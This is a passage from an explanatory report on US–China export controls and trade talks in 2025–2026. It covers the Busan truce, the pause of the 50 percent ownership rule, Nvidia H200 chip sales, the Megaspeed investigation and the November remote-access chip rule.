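| Export controls | Pause the 50 percent rule for one year | Pause the 9 October controls for one year; issue general licences for American users of rare earths and four other minerals (White House account only) |
| Tariffs | Cut the tariff linked to fentanyl from 20 to 10 percent; hold the April tariff at 10 percent until November 2026 | Suspend retaliatory tariffs announced since March 2025 |
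| Shipping | Pause measures against China's shipping and shipbuilding industries for one year | Pause its countermeasures |
| Soybeans | No commitment | Buy at least 12 million tonnes by the end of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years |
| Fentanyl | The tariff cut above | Stop shipping certain chemicals to North America |
| US chip companies | No commitment | End antitrust and other investigations |

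MOFCOM listed the two pauses of export controls as a single item. Bloomberg Government's *Trump and Xi Ease Tension With Truce on Tariffs, Rare Earths* (2025) also described them as an exchange, though at that point its only source for the American pause was Beijing. A White House spokesman confirmed it to the Times the same day.

The two governments disagreed about China's older controls. The White House claimed that general licences, which would allow approved exports without a separate application for each shipment, amounted to the "de facto removal" of all the controls China had imposed since 2023. In its account of the talks, MOFCOM promised only to suspend the measures of 9 October. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* described the status of the April controls as ambiguous, and Semafor (2025) reported that Beijing had left other restrictions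 in place. Even under the White House's version, China would still be issuing licences and could stop doing so. China had also kept its licensing system after the London talks.

The deal did not allow sales of advanced AI chips. The 50 percent rule restricted buyers based on who owned them, whereas the chip controls apply to the product and its destination. Once BIS paused the rule, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed Chinese company could again buy many ordinary American goods without a licence, but a supplier still needed a licence to send it Nvidia's best chips. Trump had said the day before the meeting that he would talk to Xi about Nvidia's Blackwell B30A, a more powerful chip than the H20, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* (2025). The White House's list of American concessions includes no chip sales.

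American companies in China were pleased. Sean Stein of the US-China Business Council called the two pauses "especially welcome news" and said the tariff cut and China's promises on fentanyl had prepared the way for more American farm and energy exports.

### The argument over precedent

The Times judged that the Busan deal had largely returned the two countries to an earlier truce, much as it had said of the London talks in June. It singled out the pause of the 50 percent rule as a precedent. Former officials and analysts told the newspaper that the pause appeared to be one of the first times the United States had made a concession on a security-related technology control in a trade negotiation.

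Padilla said that American officials under many presidents had given the same prepared refusal when Beijing asked them to roll back export controls. "Export controls have now become a tradable item in the relationship," he told the Times. "You've discarded decades of precedent." Brett Fetterly of the Asia Group, a consultancy, agreed that Beijing had achieved a long-term goal.

Padilla was right that the controls had become tradable, but the precedent against trading them had already weakened. Trump had eased the punishment of ZTE in 2018 during trade talks, and Bown wrote in 2020 that Trump had used export control decisions as "bargaining chips," the same phrase the Times put in its headline five years later. Padilla himself had said in July, about the H20, that China had finally succeeded in making security controls negotiable. In October, Just Security described a shift from "a narrow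 national security tool to a broader trade policy instrument," citing that summer's negotiations. The Times's wording, "one of the first," fits this history better than Padilla's.

The Busan deal still went further than the earlier cases. ZTE was one company, and it paid heavily for its reprieve. The summer's controls on chip design software and jet engine parts applied more broadly, but officials had imposed them to restart magnet shipments, and Transport Topics reported that they did not seem "intended to stick." Washington could withdraw them without giving up any protection it had thought necessary in April. The H20 ban did have a security purpose, but no published agreement mentioned the chip.

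BIS issued the 50 percent rule as a lasting security measure. Bloomberg reported in June that officials were trying to time it to avoid upsetting the talks, which suggests that they had not designed it as leverage. In the rule's text, BIS spent several pages explaining why it needed the rule and concluded that the old standard was "not sufficient to adequately protect U.S. national security or foreign policy interests." It also asked whether the threshold should be lower than 50 percent. Six weeks after issuing the rule, BIS brought the old standard back for a year.

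There is no public evidence that the danger had changed in those six weeks, and China had not promised that listed companies would stop buying through subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) gives no reason for the pause and does not mention China. BIS stated that it had not considered the public comments on the rule, so exporters' complaints were not the formal reason either.

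If WireScreen's estimate is about right, the pause lifted the restrictions on more than 18,000 Chinese companies at once. Removing a single name from the Entity List normally takes a unanimous vote of a committee drawn from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and sometimes the Treasury.

A reasonable defence of the trade is that the United States gave up little for what it received. The rule was only a month old, so giving it up left US controls almost as they had been in August. Every company that BIS had listed by name stayed on the list, and BIS could still add subsidiaries one by one. In return, China suspended controls that could have interrupted production in factories around the world.

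But the defence depends on the pause being temporary. In the same document that paused the rule, BIS set the restrictions to return automatically on 10 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025), however, a ministry spokesperson said on 11 November 2025 that the two countries would keep discussing what should happen after the year was up. The return of an American security rule had become a subject for trade talks, and BIS later postponed that return.

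### Why Washington gave way

The most direct explanation is that American industry could not go without Chinese minerals for long. Some analysts told the Times that the administration may have had little choice, and industry executives said minerals and magnets were running short again that autumn. The Wire China concluded that Beijing's restrictions had "forced Washington to delay a major export control expansion." People who accept this explanation still disagree about how the United States got into a weak position.

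Some analysts in the Times article blamed Washington's own technology controls. The United States had spent years using a worldwide licensing system to keep advanced chips from China, so China built one too. Emily Benson of the consultancy Minerva Technology Futures found it "sort of surprising" that American officials had not seen this coming. Many provisions of Notice 61 are modeled on American rules, which supports her view. But the American example explains China's method better than its timing, because China had the necessary law and refineries for years before it put these seven rare earths under worldwide licensing in April 2025.

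Others blamed Trump's tariffs, which they said gave Beijing an occasion to try out its new system. The dates fit, as China announced the April controls two days after Trump announced his tariffs. These critics also thought the administration had no coherent China strategy, and that this let Beijing ask for changes it had wanted for years. The two explanations could both be true. China may have learned the method from BIS and waited for a trade war to use it.

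American departments also appear to have been working against each other. BIS had published its Huawei guidance the day after the Geneva truce, and it issued the 50 percent rule shortly after Trump and Xi spoke by phone in September. Some officials privately complained to the Times about the Commerce Department's timing. People familiar with the matter said that Commerce had told colleagues the rule fixed a loophole, and that officials at the Treasury and elsewhere were surprised by how broad it was.

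BIS wrote in the rule's official text that it had consulted the Treasury, along with the Defense, Energy and State departments, which complicates that story. Treasury officials may have approved a rule modelled on their own without anyone telling them how many Chinese companies it would cover. Or unnamed officials may have been shifting the blame after China retaliated. The news site Domino Theory suggests the rule was less of an accident, citing experts who say that BIS staff are more sceptical of China than Trump is.

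The National Security Council, the White House body that normally coordinates China policy, might have caught the problem, but its influence had shrunk after the administration fired several officials on suspicion of political disloyalty. That would help explain why the United States issued a rule in September and traded it away in October, though even a stronger council could not have solved the magnet supply problem.

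Chinese officials claimed that the 50 percent rule broke a consensus from earlier talks. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, denied that American actions had provoked China. He told CNBC the week before Busan that Chinese officials were "using anything else that has happened as a pretext" for seeking economic control over the world. He said the United States had kept its promise to lower tariffs in return for rare earths, but China had not kept its own.

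Greer had a point about the earlier agreements, since the published Geneva text contains no American promise to refrain from new export controls. He may also have been partly right about the pretext. Notice 61 specifies the number of layers in a memory chip and includes a template for suppliers to fill in, and officials are unlikely to have drafted all of it in ten days. They had probably prepared the controls earlier and used the 50 percent rule as the occasion to issue them. But Beijing also wanted the rule itself gone. MOFCOM listed the pause second among the results of the talks, after tariffs and ahead of shipping, fentanyl and farm goods.

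## AI chip sales and later Trump–Xi meetings, December 2025 to December 2026

### What the H200 decision allowed

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after the Busan deal, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" in China, according to Boak's Associated Press report *Trump approves sale of more advanced Nvidia computer chips used in AI* (2025). The US government would take 25 percent of the proceeds. The Institute for Progress estimated that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best AI chip Nvidia could legally sell in China (*US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, 2025, a Reuters report in The Express Tribune). Trump kept the ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

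In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously reviewed applications to sell advanced computing chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it expected to refuse them. It now decides case by case on chips below set limits for computing power and memory speed, provided the sale meets several conditions. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity needed for American customers' chips. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must list any users in China and a few other countries who will have remote access to the chips.

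Under the most important condition, a company's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for use in America, it could send up to 500,000 to China. BIS set no fixed ceiling, so the allowance grows with American sales.

Nvidia has the chips made in Taiwan, but BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to ship them to China from abroad, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The chips must therefore go to the United States first, where an independent laboratory tests a sample. The government collects its share through a 25 percent import duty that Trump imposed on such chips on 14 January. It probably does so this way because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

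### The arguments over selling it

A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that officials saw the decision as a compromise. As with the H20, they feared that a complete ban would help Huawei. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, similarly argued that Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips even if they are worse, and that the American ban had been advancing that goal. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), citing one person familiar with the deliberations, reported that Trump had concluded the security risk was lower because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance.

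Huawei can match an Nvidia system by linking more chips together, but it cannot make many chips, which weakens the comparison between the two companies. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Phillips-Robins (2025) put the H200 about 30 percent ahead of Huawei's best chip. He also cited estimates that American firms would produce at least twenty times as many chips as Chinese firms in 2025, adjusted for performance. He thought Beijing would keep Chinese companies buying from Huawei and let them use foreign chips to fill the gap. In that case, H200 sales would mostly add to China's computing power, and Huawei would lose few customers.

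Critics therefore cared more about the number of chips than about which model was sold. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that a company can train the most advanced AI models in a data centre built from large numbers of older chips. He thought that three million H200s, a figure he considered possible for 2026, would at least triple the compute China could add that year. Phillips-Robins was less alarmed, though he cited an estimate that China would buy more than two million if nothing stopped it, cutting the American lead in installed AI compute from over ten times to between 1.2 and 5 times. But a couple of hundred thousand would leave most of that lead in place, and many would replace chips that Chinese companies already got by smuggling or used remotely.

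Swanson's reporting mainly concerns the military objection. *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), which she and Tripp Mickle published in The New York Times around 1 June, describes an analysis of 3,800 Chinese procurement records by WireScreen, the data company whose estimate of the 50 percent rule the Times had used in 2025. WireScreen found more than 500 cases since 2019 in which military units had sought Nvidia chips. Its analyst, John Costello, said the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping China's military.

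Swanson and Mickle were more careful than Costello, noting that the records showed suppliers agreeing to deliver chips but did not document final delivery. Nvidia replied that the quantities were far too small for advanced AI, which typically needs 100,000 chips or more, and that China had plenty of its own chips for military purposes. Nvidia's first point is fair for training large models, though a military laboratory can do useful work with far fewer chips. Costello also thought the controls had slowed military buyers, and said the buyers took about a year to adapt.

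### Trade or lobbying?

Eric Hirschhorn, a senior Commerce Department official under Obama, told Reuters that it was "a terrible mistake to trade off national security for advantages in trade." But the trade advantage is hard to find. Phillips-Robins noted that Trump had already won his truce in October without offering chips, and saw little logic in allowing their sale six weeks later for nothing visible in return. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the new policy, mentions no Chinese concession. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, justified the sales as good for American technology, whereas six months earlier cabinet members had openly tied H20 chip sales to magnets.

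The evidence for lobbying is better. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had campaigned for the sales and met Trump to discuss export controls the week before the announcement. In the Times's DealBook newsletter, Sorkin (2025) called the decision a huge win for Huang (*Nvidia Can Sell More Chips in China. Now What?*). Swanson did not write that newsletter, but she and Mickle made a similar connection in June, introducing the H200 decision by saying that Trump had become "a close ally of Mr. Huang."

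Diplomacy probably still made the H200 decision easier. Trump told Xi about it and wrote that Xi "responded positively." Ryan Hass, a former US diplomat now at the Brookings Institution, thought Trump wanted business for American companies and no conflict with China, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China*. In the middle of a trade war, Trump might have refused even after listening to Huang. But on the public evidence, Nvidia's lobbying explains the decision better than a bargain with Beijing, while the pause of the 50 percent rule was plainly a bargain.

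Members of Congress from both parties saw the decision as a loss of control over security policy. Democratic senators called it a "colossal economic and national security failure," and Republicans including John Moolenaar, chair of the House China committee, also objected. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip exports. Swanson and Mickle reported in June that the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate, and that Trump might not sign it.

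### Beijing limits its own purchases

China was slow to buy the chips. Within a week of the announcement, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who had backed the sales, complained that "They're rejecting our chips," according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Beijing later authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy a total of 400,000 H200s, but the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* found that the companies had not placed orders under those approvals. Chinese officials were considering requiring buyers to purchase a quota of Chinese chips with every H200 order. By early February, the US State Department was holding up licences while it pressed for tighter conditions.

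By the time Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the US government had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. The maximum total, roughly 750,000 chips, was well above the number Phillips-Robins thought harmless but well below the millions he feared. Nvidia had not delivered any as of mid-May.

Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that chip export controls had not been a subject of Trump's talks with Xi, but Trump said the H200 had come up. Both may be right. The United States had already agreed to sell the H200, and the remaining obstacle was Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy it, so Trump could have asked Xi about purchases without offering to change any American rule. In 2023, by contrast, China had asked the United States to ease the controls, and Gina Raimondo had refused.

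On 31 May, soon after the summit, the administration tightened its rules slightly with a notice that companies need a licence to sell controlled chips to Chinese companies and their subsidiaries anywhere in the world. It called the notice a clarification. McGuire told the Times that the administration had itself made such sales legally possible in 2025 by scrapping Biden's worldwide chip rule. But BIS had said in January that it would normally refuse licences for these sales, so the notice does look more like a clarification than a new policy. Even so, a government that had just agreed in Beijing to go easy on chips would probably not have issued it.

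Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September. Democrats in Congress, who had opposed the H200 sales, did not want chip controls to be negotiated at all. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the combined results of the Beijing and Washington meetings: bodies to manage trade and investment, a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, better communication about the risks of AI, and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027. The list includes no new American concession on chips.

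### Megaspeed

The effect of a licence requirement depends on how well it is enforced. *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), by Swanson, Tripp Mickle, Paul Mozur and colleagues, examined Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that a Chinese gaming company had split off in 2023. The New York Times published the article in October 2025, about three weeks before the Busan meeting. Megaspeed had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia technology in about a year, and the Commerce Department was investigating whether it was helping Chinese companies get round American export controls.

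The reporters visited sites in four countries, examined shipment and business records and interviewed more than 30 people. They found that Megaspeed had put the chips in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. They noted that this was not necessarily illegal. American officials also suspected that some of the chips had been sent on to China, which would be illegal, but they had no conclusive evidence. Police in Singapore told the Times that they were also investigating the company.

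Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said that the company had checked Megaspeed's ownership and found no Chinese shareholders. He said that Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed's sites several times, most recently that week, and "found no evidence of diversion." Megaspeed said that it complied with all applicable laws. These statements do not directly contradict the officials' suspicions, because chips can remain in Malaysia, where Nvidia saw them, and still be used mostly by Chinese customers.

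On 9 November 2026 Swanson and Devlin Barrett reported that the Commerce Department had stopped its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the agents running it. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises their account. In August 2025 Teter emailed the agents, who work for BIS, that Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the Times that Kessler had told them in reply to keep handling the case strictly according to the rules.

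Some officials nevertheless thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work and took over. People familiar with the matter said the transfer was meant to protect the investigation from any appearance of compromise, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026).

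Teter's email did not immediately stop the Commerce inquiry, which the Times described as active in October 2025, two months later. The case also moved to prosecutors who can bring criminal charges, which a company trying to end an investigation would not want. The Times wrote that it was unclear what had led Teter to write. The episode does show how close Nvidia was to the officials who regulated it. In the same month as the email, the administration was settling the terms on which Nvidia could sell the H20 in China, and the company was seeking licences from the department that was investigating one of its largest customers.

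The government confirmed the investigation about a week after the article. In a joint statement, Commerce and Justice said Commerce had begun examining Megaspeed in 2024 and that Justice was now leading a criminal inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, challenged how Commerce had handled restrictions on the company. Other Democrats began looking into whether Nvidia's contacts with officials had influenced the case, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). Prosecutors had announced no charges by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

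Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and has since returned to the job. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, is due to testify to the Senate on 17 December. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, which will give them more power to demand answers.

### The November rule

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen, the United States announced a rule aimed at the kind of remote service the Times had described a year earlier. The rule, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as covering remote access to AI chips, requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

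Earlier controls depended mainly on where a chip was going and who was buying it. A Malaysian company with no Chinese owners could buy Nvidia chips and rent them out to an AI developer in Beijing. The controls on sales to China did not cover this arrangement, because the chips never entered China and no Chinese company owned them. Under the November rule, a data centre also needs an American licence for its chips if Chinese companies use a significant share of its computing power.

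This could hurt Chinese AI companies more than the H200 sales help them. They had come to depend on foreign data centres for the best Nvidia chips, which they could not import. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. However, BIS could still approve many of the licence applications.

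The timing makes it hard to argue that chip policy had simply become part of trade diplomacy. In the summer of 2025, BIS had reportedly avoided tough moves on China for the sake of the talks. But in November 2026 the administration announced a tough rule in the week of a summit, and it took effect on the day the leaders met. The rule also didn't suit Nvidia, which sells chips to those data centres.

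There are less flattering explanations. The administration may have wanted something new to trade, as it had with chip design software in May 2025, although Trump did not use the rule as leverage in Shenzhen. The administration had also just spent a week answering questions about Megaspeed, and the Republicans had just lost Congress. BIS is unlikely to have written a rule of this kind in a week, but embarrassment over Megaspeed could well have affected when the rule came out.

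China's reaction was mild compared with the previous year, when Beijing answered the 50 percent rule with new controls within ten days. This time Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which Ng reports he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Beijing had already proposed its own new export controls on AI, biopharmaceutical and solar technology. China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) lists the proposal among its coverage from early November, two weeks before the American rule.

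### Shenzhen and the one-year pauses

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the annual summit of Pacific Rim economies. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed tariff cuts and larger Chinese purchases of American farm goods, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed to keep to the truce. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology.

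George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that progress on farm trade was relatively easy compared with AI and chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something that would show results. Raimondo would have preferred roughly this arrangement, with soybeans in the trade talks and chips outside them. But the American government no longer refused on principle to discuss the controls, so keeping them out of the talks now depended on what the two leaders found convenient to discuss.

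The pauses agreed in Busan show that export controls were still part of the bargain. The 50 percent rule was due to return on 10 November 2026, but BIS postponed it, so the rule has been in force for only about six weeks.

It is less certain whether China's October controls stayed suspended. Beijing would have had little reason to bring them back while the American rule stayed on hold and both governments promised to maintain the truce. However, the Chinese extension described in EconoTimes' *APEC Trade and AI Agenda Coincides with Separate Trump-Xi-Putin Talks* (2026) concerned a tariff, a 24 percent surcharge on American goods that Beijing would keep suspended for two months from 10 November.

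The extension lasts only until 10 January 2027. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal could strain relations before then. Trump and Xi expect to meet once more before the deadline, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.
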